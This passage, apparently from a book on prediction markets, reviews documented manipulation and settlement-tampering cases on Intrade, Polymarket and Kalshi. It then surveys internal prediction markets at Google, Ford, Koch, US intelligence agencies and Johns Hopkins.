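In 2012 the biggest market on the US presidential election was on Intrade, an exchange that closed the following year. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, analysed every trade in that market and found that one account lost $6.9 million betting on Mitt Romney against Barack Obama. The account supplied about a quarter of all the money staked on Romney. *The Romney Whale* (Sethi, 2013) reports a loss of almost $4 million, but covers only the final two weeks.

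Betting on only one side is not suspicious in itself, since 87% of Intrade's traders never changed sides. The account's behaviour on election day is more suspicious. That afternoon, Intrade's order book contained offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 cents. Rothschild and Sethi traced the offers to this account through the trades that followed.

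As votes came in, Obama's price rose on Betfair, a larger exchange, but stayed near 70 cents on Intrade for hours. To push it higher, traders first had to buy every contract on offer at 70 cents. At 7:30 pm that would have taken more than $100,000, and they couldn't send new money to Intrade that quickly. The account spent over $375,000 in the next 90 minutes to hold the price. It withdrew at about 9 pm, just as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state, and Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's level.

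A trader who sincerely expected Romney to win would have done better on Betfair, where Romney contracts had been 5 to 10 points cheaper for months. Paying 23 cents instead of 30 buys about 30% more contracts. But Betfair was harder to use, especially for Americans, so the trader may still have been sincere. The trader might also have been insuring other investments. Share prices rose and fell with the Republican candidate's chances in 2004, but not in 2012. When Obama did badly in the first debate, the price of his contracts fell from 71 to about 65 cents, and share prices slipped slightly too.

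Rothschild and Sethi think the most likely motive was political, to keep up donations, morale and turnout. The strongest evidence is the size of the offers left standing while results arrived. A trader who cared about profit would have withdrawn them, because better-informed people could accept them. The researchers doubt the plan worked, because anyone could see that Betfair's price was different.

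In theory, the chance to profit from a manipulator's losses should attract traders who correct the price. That chance existed on Intrade, where the most profitable trader made $867,059, mostly by betting on Obama. But correcting the price required money already at the exchange, and there wasn't enough of it that evening.

### The French trader who backed Trump

In 2024 a man who called himself Théo staked more than $30 million on Donald Trump through four Polymarket accounts, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima republished. Trump's price rose as Théo bought. Shortly before the election, Théo's accounts held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the presidency and over 40% of those on Trump winning the popular vote. He told the Journal that he had no political agenda and thought the polls were underestimating Trump.

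Much of his behaviour fits that explanation. He spread his purchases over weeks to avoid a price spike, which gets a buyer a better price but attracts less attention. When other traders noticed his first account, they stopped offering good prices to protect themselves from adverse selection, because they couldn't tell whether he knew something they didn't. He then opened three more accounts to hide his buying.

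He also paid the polling company YouGov to ask people how they expected their neighbours to vote, according to a Free Press article that Grey Swan Fraternity reposted. He concluded from the answers that Kamala Harris was very unlikely to win all of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. If Trump had a 60% chance in each state and the results were independent, her chance of winning all three would be about 6%. But polling errors tend to go the same way in similar states, so her chance was probably higher.

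The size of his bet is also consistent with sincere belief. He put Trump's chance at 80% to 90% and began buying at roughly 50 cents. At that price, a bettor with those beliefs would stake 60% to 80% of their wealth under Kelly's formula, and he said the $30 million was most of his available cash and investments.

The Journal couldn't confirm that the money was his own, or rule out links to Trump's allies. Using four accounts could also make one person's opinion look like several people's. Even so, the evidence that he was sincere is much stronger than in the Romney case, where the trader put up large visible offers at the worst possible time. Free Malaysia Today's *Gambler hits US$85mil jackpot betting on Trump win* (2024) reports a blockchain analysis firm's estimate of his winnings. His profit doesn't show that his probability was right, because Trump would also have won more often than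 not with a 55% chance.

His motive matters less to someone who only reads the price. If a rich trader is badly wrong, the price misleads people whether or not he believes what he is betting on. A market with few large traders on the other side can't correct the price quickly in either case.

### When a price jump becomes news

A false price can have a lasting effect if a journalist quotes it before other traders correct it. To study how often this might happen, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, identified 44,976 occasions in 2024 and 2025 when heavy one-sided trading accompanied a price move of at least five points. They also matched 918 sentences in news articles to the market whose odds each quoted.

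In the days after such a move, journalists quoted the market's odds about 33% more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. This doesn't show that price moves cause coverage, because an event such as a candidate's bad debate can produce both heavy trading and more articles. The researchers don't claim that any of the moves were manipulation.

They had expected large moves to attract the most coverage. In fact, how much people had already traded in the market was a much better predictor. Journalists rarely quote obscure markets, which are cheap to move, and more often quote prominent ones, which are expensive to move:

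| | Least prominent fifth of markets | Most prominent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical net buying that accompanied a five-point move | $5,171 | $56,927 |
| Share of moves with a news quotation within seven days | 0.55% | 6.93% |
| Net buying per quoted move | About $940,000 | About $820,000 |

The last row is the first divided by the second. In the most prominent markets, someone would have to push the price about 14 times, at $57,000 each time, to expect one quotation, for a total of about $800,000. The total for political markets is lower, at $455,000.

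These amounts overstate the cost to a manipulator, because he gets contracts in return. Suppose Max spends $57,000 pushing a price from 50 to 55 cents when the true chance is 50%. He pays about 52.5 cents on average for contracts worth 50, so he expects to lose about $2,700. Fourteen pushes would lose him about $38,000, although he would still need $57,000 for each one. On the other hand, real news caused many of the moves in the study, and journalists may be less likely to quote a price that moves for no visible reason.

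A campaign could afford either amount. The price may fall back within a day, but the article stays online, and its readers may never learn of the drop.

### Why a payout invites tampering

If the Romney trader was a manipulator, his gain had to come from outside the market, because he was paying more for contracts than they were worth. Other traders profit from that kind of manipulation if they can tell that the price is wrong.

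Traders in event contracts can also profit within the market by changing the outcome, as when a minister's aide bets on a delay and then causes it. They can profit just as much by getting a false result into the official record. Researching the event doesn't protect the traders on the other side unless they also forecast the tampering.

A person can influence the event itself, the way somebody describes it, or the decision that settles the contract. A single person can't easily change the result of a presidential election, but many contracts depend on something much smaller. Macey and Enriques call these contracts "corruption-prone" and think exchanges should refuse to list them.

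### Pushing Bitcoin in the last ten seconds

In Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, "Up" paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of the five minutes as at the start, and "Down" paid $1 if it wasn't. Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges, supplied both prices. Until August 2026, each was the price at a single instant.

Dai and colleagues studied the contract from its launch on February 12 to April 8, 2026. In a typical five-minute window, people traded about 105,000 contracts worth at most $1 each, while Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, handled $3.15 million in Bitcoin. Manipulating the larger market can still be profitable, because a manipulator needs only a slight change in the Bitcoin price at the end of the window and doesn't have to match the whole window's trading.

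Suppose Bitcoin starts a window at $100,000 and stands at $99,980 with ten seconds left, so that Up contracts cost 8 cents. Max could do the following:

1. He buys 10,000 Up contracts for $800.
2. In the final seconds he buys $300,000 of Bitcoin, hoping to lift the price to $100,000 or more.
3. If it gets there, his contracts pay $10,000.
4. He sells the Bitcoin as its price slips back. If he loses 0.03% on it, that costs him $90.

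If this works one time in three, Max expects to gain about $2,400 a try before fees. Moving the price takes the least money overnight and at weekends, which is when bursts of late orders were most common.

The researchers found the pattern that such a strategy would leave. After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%, compared with the rest of the window and with the months before the contract existed. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract's price was still between 40 and 60 cents, where a small push is most likely to decide the outcome. The Binance price also reversed part of its last move within the next ten seconds, by about a quarter in these close windows and a tenth in the others, whereas a move caused by real news would normally last.

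They then picked out the 10% of windows with the biggest late bursts relative to the window's usual trading. Some bursts backed the side that the market thought would lose:

| Price of the favourite ten seconds before the end | Other side won in normal windows | Other side won after a burst in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60¢ | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70¢ | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80¢ | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90¢ | 9% | 54% |
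| 90¢ or more | 1% | 34% |

Bets that looked nearly certain therefore lost about a third of the time when a burst went against them. The table alone doesn't prove manipulation, because a burst of orders in response to news would also overturn some favourites. In windows where one side was at 90 cents or more, half of the bursts backed that side, which would gain a manipulator little, so some of the bursts must have been ordinary trading.

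The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold many Up contracts loses if Bitcoin rises, so she might buy Bitcoin to protect herself. But a contract at 95 cents barely responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so there is little to hedge. Market makers' positions also built up gradually during the five minutes, while the orders on Binance arrived in a burst at the end.

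### Who won and who paid

Dai and colleagues classed an account as a likely manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the windows with big bursts and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 qualified. They made $8.2 million in those windows and almost nothing in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million.

The profit total probably includes some luck, because the researchers chose the accounts by their profits in those windows, and lucky traders would also break even elsewhere. The total leaves out trading fees and whatever the manipulators lost on Bitcoin.

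Market makers lost little because, near the end of close windows, they offered about 64% less near the current price than in other windows. On Binance, market makers offered more. A late order there was now less likely to come from someone with real information about Bitcoin, so trading against it was safer.

### The change to a 60-second average

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled in the same way, but the late increase in one-sided trading was only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the longer window, which gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so a small push seldom changes the winner.

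They posted the first version of their study on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported it in mid-July. On July 30 Polymarket announced that it would use an average price for settlement. From August 14 the five-minute contract used a 60-second average, so a ten-second push could move the settlement price only about a sixth as much.

The researchers compared the 79 days before the change began with 79 days under the new rule:

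| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra one-sided trading in the last ten seconds, relative to the months before the contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Share of windows with a big late burst | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Wins against a favourite at 90¢ or more, after a burst against it | 27% | 2.5% |
| Profit in windows with a burst, for 921 likely manipulators | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The fall in profit is large but not the best evidence, because the researchers chose the 921 accounts for their earlier profits, and accounts that had merely been lucky would also have stopped winning. Some of the fall in upsets comes from the averaging itself, which makes it harder for any late move, honest or not, to change the result.

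Better evidence comes from the orders on Binance. The new rule didn't change Bitcoin itself, so people reacting to news had no reason to change their behaviour. Before the rule, the extra late trading in close windows was more than three times that in other windows. Afterwards it disappeared, as we would expect if people had been trading Bitcoin to win bets. There was also little sign that manipulators had switched to spreading their orders over the full minute.

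### An altered map and a heated thermometer

In November 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in Ukraine. The rules, which Struct reproduces, counted a particular intersection as captured if any part of it was red on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, by the end of November 15. The contract would still pay if Russia later lost the intersection, so a false mark lasting only a few minutes could trigger a payout.

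Russian troops had apparently not reached the intersection, and the contract's price was falling towards zero. Then somebody coloured the intersection red on the map of Ukraine's front line, the contract paid out, and by the next morning the red area had gone, according to Responsible Statecraft. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the edit to the morning of November 15, while the think tank puts it on the following night.

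In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War called the edit unauthorised and apologised. It now displays a note while staff are changing the map, so that readers know the day's version isn't final. The statement doesn't mention betting, and the link between the edit and betting is inferred from the timing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute fired a member of staff, and the winnings were probably in the mid six figures.

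A similar suspicion arose in Paris in April 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that Polymarket settled bets on the city's temperature with a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 6 the sensor's reading rose 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although forecasters had expected about 18°C and other sources showed no such jump. One user who had bet on a high reading made almost €30,000. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the French weather service complained to the police about possible tampering. Online guesses that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter remain unproven.

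Someone can manipulate a weather contract even though nobody can be an insider on tomorrow's weather. A person with a heat source can change the recorded temperature if the exchange relies on one instrument. If the exchange used the median of several sensors, that person would have to tamper with most of them.

Some bettors try to change a source by threatening the person who produces it. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Fabian's *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* describes death threats from people who wanted him to rewrite the report. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes one message that gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". If he had given in, readers who had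 never heard of the contract would have got false news about a war.

### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

A bettor who can influence the people who settle the contract doesn't need to change the source. On Kalshi, employees decide disputed questions. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on them, staking some of their holdings. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to voters on the winning side.

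The system rewards people for voting with the majority. It works if everyone expects everyone else to choose the correct answer, because then the correct answer is also the safe choice. But a voter who is sure the answer is No and expects most votes to go to Yes can expect to lose money by voting honestly. Holders also have a longer-term reason to be honest, since their currency will lose value if people stop trusting the votes.

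In early 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten describes how the vote to settle it went wrong. In February the two countries seemed to have agreed, but voters decided this wasn't a full agreement, and the deal then fell apart. In March a group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, then repeatedly asked for the contract to settle as Yes because of February's events.

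The vote moved towards Yes. Two minutes before it closed, a Polymarket employee said that the answer should be No. Voters nearly always follow the company's recommendation, but they had no time to switch, so Polymarket's representatives changed their recommendation to Yes. The final count was 99% for Yes. This near-unanimous result reflects how voters expected one another to vote, and is very little evidence of whether Ukraine had agreed to a deal.

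Alexander says this is the only case he knows of in which the voting system truly broke down. Most disputes come from unclear rules. Traders staked over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and then argued about whether his jacket was one. The voters changed sides several times before deciding on No. Kalshi settled a contract on the size of the Oscars audience using the first figure The New York Times published, and didn't change the result when the newspaper reported a higher one the next day.

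Forecasters could lose money on these questions without anyone cheating. Someone who correctly predicted the Oscars audience lost to someone who predicted which audience figure would be used for settlement. When Alexander was writing, Polymarket settled about a thousand contracts a month and Kalshi about five thousand, so a few notorious disputes are weak evidence of how reliable a typical settlement is. They are more worrying for contracts on wars and diplomacy, where words like "invasion" and "agreement" have no exact meaning.

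### The Coinbase chief executive's list of words

Kalshi and Polymarket also let traders bet on which words a company's executives will say during a call with investors. At the end of one such call, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had been following the betting. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3", and anyone who had bet against those words lost.

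Armstrong probably didn't do it for the money, since traders had staked about $50,000 on the market and he was worth about $10 billion. He later called his comments trolling. But a less wealthy executive, or an assistant who writes the script, could do the same thing for profit, and listeners would have no reason to notice if the words came up naturally.

### Which manipulation harms the forecast

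In these cases, the harm falls almost entirely on other bettors. Armstrong's list cost some of them money, but hardly anyone outside the market needed to know whether he would say "Web3", or needs to know whether Bitcoin will be slightly higher in five minutes. The Bitcoin pushes did move a price that other people use, though the part of each move that reversed did so within seconds.

The election trades could directly harm a forecast that millions of people wanted. A voter or donor who saw Obama at 70 cents on Intrade got a worse forecast than one who looked at Betfair, where better-informed traders put his chance much higher.

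If traders believe that someone might tamper with a source, the market's price can be a misleading forecast even if nobody does. Suppose Russia has a 1% chance of capturing an intersection by the deadline, and traders think there is also a 4% chance that someone will falsely colour it red on the map used to settle the market. A Yes contract is then worth about 5 cents. That price is a good forecast of what the map will show, but a newspaper that reads it as the chance of a Russian advance will overstate that chance fivefold.

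False settlements also distort the evidence on accuracy. If a contract costs 1 cent because the town is safe, but an altered map makes it pay out, a researcher who relies on the official result will record a squared error of 0.98, almost the worst possible score, for a forecast that was right. A few such cases would hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of contracts, but they could matter in a study of a few dozen questions about a war.

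### Wash trading

Some traders distort volume figures without trying to change a price or an outcome. In wash trading, a person buys from himself, usually through two accounts, to make a market look busy or to earn rewards for high volume. Fortune (2024) reported on researchers' evidence of wash trading at Polymarket shortly before the presidential election. Allen Sirolly and colleagues later estimated that it made up about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume, a figure that Macey and Enriques cite.

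Suppose Max passes 1,000 contracts back and forth between two accounts 100 times. The exchange records 100,000 contracts traded, although Max has taken no risk and nobody has learned anything. If he trades at the current price, the forecast doesn't get worse.

Wash trading distorts volume more than any other measure. It inflates the platforms' totals and can change how popular different subjects appear. It also weakens any test of whether busier markets are more accurate, because some markets that look busy have few real traders. Ibrahim and Zaki used past volume to measure a market's prominence, so they may have classed some obscure markets as prominent. Calculations that weight prices by the number or size of trades can also give too much weight to markets where people trade with themselves.

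If Max holds opposite bets in his two accounts until the contract settles, a researcher who counts accounts will find one winner and one loser, though Max broke even. So the share of accounts that lose money is an uncertain guide to the share of people who do. Total profits are more reliable, since Max's gain in one account cancels his loss in the other.

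## Private markets: what companies and agencies found

A private market, open only to members of one organisation or an invited group, is meant to get insiders' information without the theft and cheating. Strumpf (2009), introducing *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, explains that staff who see a project going wrong report to managers who may look bad if the news travels further up, so executives tend to hear an overly cheerful version. A market lets those staff put what they know into a price that the chief executive can read.

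Suppose managers give a product an 80% chance of shipping by June, and a tester called Nora has just watched it fail. On a public exchange she would be an insider taking strangers' money, but her employer wants people like her to trade in its internal market. Everyone starts with the same number of points, and the company's software takes the other side of each trade, as under Hanson's scoring rule. If Nora moves the price from 80% to 30% and the product is late, she wins points that count towards a small prize, and no trader loses money.

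### What trust can replace

A company that runs its own market has a list of its traders, while public exchanges have to search trading records for suspicious accounts whose owners are often hard to trace. If an employee opens a second account or tampers with a result, the administrator can cancel the points and the employer can discipline the employee. Nora doesn't breach a duty of confidence by trading there, because she owes that duty to the company that runs the market.

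Strumpf thinks staff will be frank only if they can trade anonymously, which seems to conflict with holding cheats to account. An organisation can have both if only the administrator sees the names, but then staff have to trust the administrator not to pass them on.

A company that trusts its staff must still decide what colleagues may know about one another's work. Every other member learns from Nora's trade that something is wrong with the product. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013) that Google left some projects out of its market because too many people would have seen the prices. Google also ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

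A private market also needs enough traders, useful questions and a manager who will act on the answers, and trust doesn't provide these. Companies and agencies have found them harder to get than accurate prices.

### Company markets against in-house forecasts

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a privately owned maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. Cowgill had helped set up Google's market as an employee there. The last row of the table compares each market's average squared error with that of the company's experts.

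| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly vehicle sales, popularity of new car features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Reward | $10,000 a quarter in raffle prizes | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
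| Market's squared error against experts' | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The Ford comparison is the most demanding, because the company employs experts to forecast sales and plans production around their figures. The market's squared error was 26% lower than the experts', so if the experts typically missed a week's sales by 1,000 vehicles, the market would have missed by about 860. The test covered only 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The experts still knew something the traders didn't, since the best combination of the two forecasts gave the experts more than a third of the weight.

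The Google and Koch results are statistically stronger, but the forecasts the markets were compared with were less serious. In most cases an expert had only divided the possible outcomes into ranges that seemed equally likely, or picked a figure that the outcome seemed equally likely to be above or below. The traders saw those choices before they bet, so they could start from the expert's opinion and improve on it.

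These markets did well with very small prizes or none. Google's prizes came to between $25 and $100 a quarter for each active trader, and Koch paid nothing. Koch invited 58 people, and 57 of them traded, making about 220 trades each.

Other evidence suggests that play money can be enough. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) describes a contest in which his own play-money market and the largest real-money market open to Americans competed with 1,947 individual forecasters over a full American football season. The play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. The gap is too small to show that play money is better, but the result makes it hard to argue that prices are worthless unless traders risk real money.

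### Staff who bet on their own projects

Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that a contract on a project finishing on time was worth only about 25 cents when it traded at 50. Prices of contracts on demand for Google's products had no clear bias. Koch's traders, who bet on things that nobody at the company controlled, showed almost no bias.

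Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, and they tended to bet on success. They may have wanted to impress their managers, or they may have believed in their own work. Prices for good outcomes rose by three or four percentage points after a 2% rise in Google's shares, and the effect faded within a couple of days. This gives some support to the second explanation, because bets meant to impress managers wouldn't track the stock market so closely.

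Insiders on the project team made no special profit. The best traders were more likely to be programmers and people at the main offices, who understood the work without being on the team. Unlike an insider who knows the date of a military raid, an engineer who hopes to finish by June can only forecast the outcome, and may do so poorly.

The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. Traders with good results kept trading against the bias, and traders with poor results were more likely to quit. The improvement came from this selection and from what the remaining traders learned. Good traders couldn't gain influence by accumulating money, as they do in models of Kelly bettors, because Google gave everyone a fresh, equal balance each quarter.

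Ford's markets on car features show what can go wrong when traders don't have that time. Staff predicted whether focus groups would like ideas such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Ideas with mixed support among staff traded at middling prices, but focus groups never liked them enough to pass the threshold. The data cover only the first 15 days, so nobody knows whether the traders would have learned with more time. Ford said it dropped the vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier because of the trading. That was probably a safe use of the prices, since an idea that even overoptimistic traders expect to be unpopular is unlikely to succeed.

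Strumpf worries about sabotage, because an employee can make a project late much more easily than make it succeed. Few people would risk their jobs for a share of Google's raffle, but prizes large enough to pay for serious research would make sabotage more tempting. Private markets avoid this problem partly by paying very little.

A private market can also change the outcome in the company's favor. Google had tried for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and its traders thought it would fail again. A senior manager told staff that the betting had been "extremely harsh" and that the company had changed its plans as a result. It hired the executive that quarter. A study of accuracy would count any low price from before the change as a bad forecast, even though it may have helped Google make the hire.

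### Google's two attempts

Google's first market was called Prophit. According to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), about 20% of employees placed bets in its first three years, and a third of its questions were just for fun, such as how good the next *Star Wars* film would be. Prophit's founders meant to turn it into a public product. They lobbied the CFTC for permission in 2010, but after the financial crisis there was little support in Washington for new financial products. Without a public launch to work towards, the project lost its engineers, and the last bets paid out in 2011. Cowgill later wrote that the team should have treated the internal market as a product in its own right.

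Schwarz tried to act on that advice. He first built a prototype at Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, where engineers disagreed about which projects would most improve safety. A vice-president told him that the forecasts would help spread safety data between divisions, but added that his own division was trying to restrict that data. Schwarz found no manager there who would support the project.

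He launched a second company-wide market at Google, Gleangen, in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 people, or 8% of the staff, had used it, and more than 1,000 traded each month. Several times, traders gave a high probability to pandemic policies long before the company announced them.

Managers were harder to win over. Google spends heavily on computers, land and power for its data centres. Most of the managers who forecast those needs accepted that Gleangen would make their figures more accurate, but they still didn't want it. Hundreds of people worked with the existing forecasts, and managers needed figures they could explain, adjust and feed into other systems. Google also used the forecasting process to decide which parts of the business got scarce equipment, and a market price would have disrupted that.

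In 2022 Schwarz ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Staff forecast when Google would add them to its products and how large its next model would be. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's executives more than it surprised the employees who worked on such models. Schwarz realised that he should have asked what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do. Executives would have wanted those forecasts, and questions about rivals don't embarrass Google's managers.

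Gleangen did get permanent staff, and Google was still running it in August 2024. Anthropic, an AI company, announced an internal market aimed at decision-makers that summer. Private markets have not died out, but both of Google's needed a determined founder.

### The intelligence agencies' market

In 2010, US intelligence agencies opened their own prediction market on their classified network and ran it for about ten years. Analysts could trade on geopolitical questions with points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. Everyone on the network already had clearance, so secrecy did not prevent them from trading.

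The evidence that these forecasts are more accurate than traditional intelligence reports is less clear than Samotin and colleagues suggest. Researchers turned 99 predictions from 41 reports, dated 2012 to 2014, into questions for the market. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened, compared with 42 points for the probabilities inferred from the reports.

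Those five analysts had written down their own forecasts before reading the reports, and their interpretations of the reports strongly resembled those forecasts. A later reanalysis found that the analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The market was therefore more accurate than these analysts' interpretations of the reports, but not clearly more accurate than an experienced analyst working alone. It was also poorly calibrated on these questions. Of 15 events it priced at around 70%, only 4 happened.

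Better evidence might not have changed much, because hardly anyone used the forecasts. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market 10 to 20 times in its lifetime, or about once for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts. The research agency that built the market was supposed to invent methods, not operate them, so it needed to hand the market to an office that would run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it on but then gave it back, and the funding ran out in 2020.

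Samotin and colleagues asked 25 officials and analysts how such projects could survive, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including analysts' careers | 60% |
| Readers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of explanation for the forecasts | 8% |

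Analysts build their careers on knowing a subject, but a market gives a junior colleague from another office the same weight. Many also feared that their bosses would judge them on a few wrong probabilities. The interviewees had mostly worked with forecasting projects or knew the researchers, so they may have been more willing than others to blame the bureaucracy. The low figure for lack of explanation is surprising, because an unexplained number seems hard to use in a report that has to justify its conclusions.

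The agencies didn't adopt the simpler method, prediction polls, either. Their polls were more accurate than the market, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include the results in finished reports. In December 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* was still urging the intelligence agencies to use crowd forecasts.

### Why most organisations gave up

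*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland of the forecasting group Samotsvety, reviews the history of corporate prediction markets for Upstart, a lending company that was considering one of its own. It lists more than two dozen large organisations that had tried them, including Microsoft, Intel, Siemens and Goldman Sachs. Some of the results were impressive. Traders at Siemens correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the usual planning tools suggested it could be met. Most companies nevertheless stopped after a short trial. Hewlett-Packard's market, for example, seems to have ended along with the company's partnership with university researchers.

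Yagudin and colleagues are much surer that companies drop these markets than they are of the reasons. One likely reason is that questions that work well in a forecasting contest tell decision-makers little of what they need to know. Michael Story, in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, gives the example of a question about whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. Traders like it because the answer will be clear. An official wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, and the missile question covers only a small part of that. A market also gives no warning of a danger that nobody has thought to ask about.

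Cost is a second reason. If 20 employees who earn between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the answer costs between $1,000 and $40,000 in staff time. Yagudin and colleagues guess that Google's first market used about $1.5 million of employees' time over two and a half years, though they think it could be anywhere from $50,000 to $15 million. The prizes over the same period came to roughly $100,000. Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, puts the minimum cost of an internal project at six figures.

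A company also needs enough people who enjoy the work. Story thinks an employer with 100,000 staff can rely on the 100 or so keenest, but most firms have few such people. Koch managed with 57 traders, so a small group can be enough if managers choose its members well and take the results seriously.

Office politics seems to do the most damage when the market's forecast is accurate. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble for a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. The managers may have wanted to hide bad news, but they could have had better reasons. They may have already known about the problems and wanted to protect morale. At a publicly traded company, a price that pointed to failure could also have counted as inside information, which would have required the company to either bar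 staff from trading its shares or tell investors early.

Hanson, whom Yagudin and colleagues quote, thinks many decisions have purposes that nobody admits. A manager who volunteers to run a hiring committee may want an ally more than the best candidate, and a market on the candidates would expose that. Betting also gives colleagues a reason to hope one another's projects fail, and a leaderboard lets everyone see who lost.

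Story suspects that forecasters blame politics and ignorance because doing so flatters them. Even when executives are keen on the idea, he advises most of them against it. He and the Samotsvety group sell forecasts in other forms, so they too have an interest in the answer. But the case of Google's data-centre managers fits his view better than the political explanation. They believed the market would be more accurate, but rejected it because accuracy wasn't what they most needed.

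Cheaper forecasts could remove one of these obstacles. Schwarz hoped in 2024 that AI forecasters would lower the cost of company markets, and Servan-Schreiber, who now sells such forecasts, says they are now as accurate as good human crowds. An AI system can read every document the company gives it, but it can't report what Nora saw in the test room if she never wrote it down. Collecting that kind of knowledge was the main reason to have an internal market.

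### Invited groups of experts

An organisation can also invite outside forecasters and pay small prizes for accuracy. In 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did this for infectious diseases with Hypermind, Servan-Schreiber's forecasting company (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021, *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*). The team considered a market but chose a prediction poll, because doctors and epidemiologists who have never traded find it easier to state a probability than to buy a contract.

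The organizers recruited mainly through disease newsletters and professional networks, though anyone interested could join. Hypermind also invited forecasters who had done well in its own market. Over 15 months, 562 people answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many countries would report cases by a certain date. In each six-month round, first prize was $599, fifth prize was $100, and 20 other people won $50 each in a raffle that favoured good forecasters.

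The scoring rewarded people for being early as well as right. Each day, the software compared every participant's latest forecast with the group's median and gave points for beating it. People could see the group's current forecast only after entering their own. An algorithm produced the final probabilities by keeping the most recent 30% of forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and frequent updates, and moving the average closer to 0% or 100% to correct for underconfidence.

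These are the average errors on the 54 questions posted after Hypermind's forecasters joined, measured with a version of the Brier score:

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every possible answer | 0.465 |
| The median participant | 0.465 |
| Simple average of everyone's forecasts | 0.331 |
| The algorithm's combined forecast | 0.245 |

No individual participant beat the combined forecast, and half did no better than someone who knew nothing. The combined forecast was less accurate than giving every possible answer an equal chance on only 6 of the 61 questions. A group that included many epidemiologists should be expected to beat equal chances, so the comparison with its individual members is more informative.

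Medical knowledge and forecasting skill both seem to have helped. Seven of the ten best participants worked in health. Hypermind's recruits made up fewer than a quarter of the participants but took five of the top ten places, and the winner was one of the few people in both groups. Atanasov and colleagues found that selecting people by their record had also helped in the Good Judgment Project.

The project was still running when COVID-19 appeared. According to Servan-Schreiber, its participants forecast the explosive spread of the disease, and Sell later told Congress that they typically called outcomes about three weeks ahead. Kalshi's public questions about the pandemic attracted little trading, but Johns Hopkins could choose its questions without considering whether they would appeal to gamblers.

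This design avoids many of the problems with public exchanges. Participants don't trade with one another, so nobody loses money to a better-informed stranger, and one lucky bet can't make somebody influential. But it also captures less information, because nobody will spend weeks on research for a prize of a few hundred dollars, and an outside expert can't report what is happening inside a ministry or a company.

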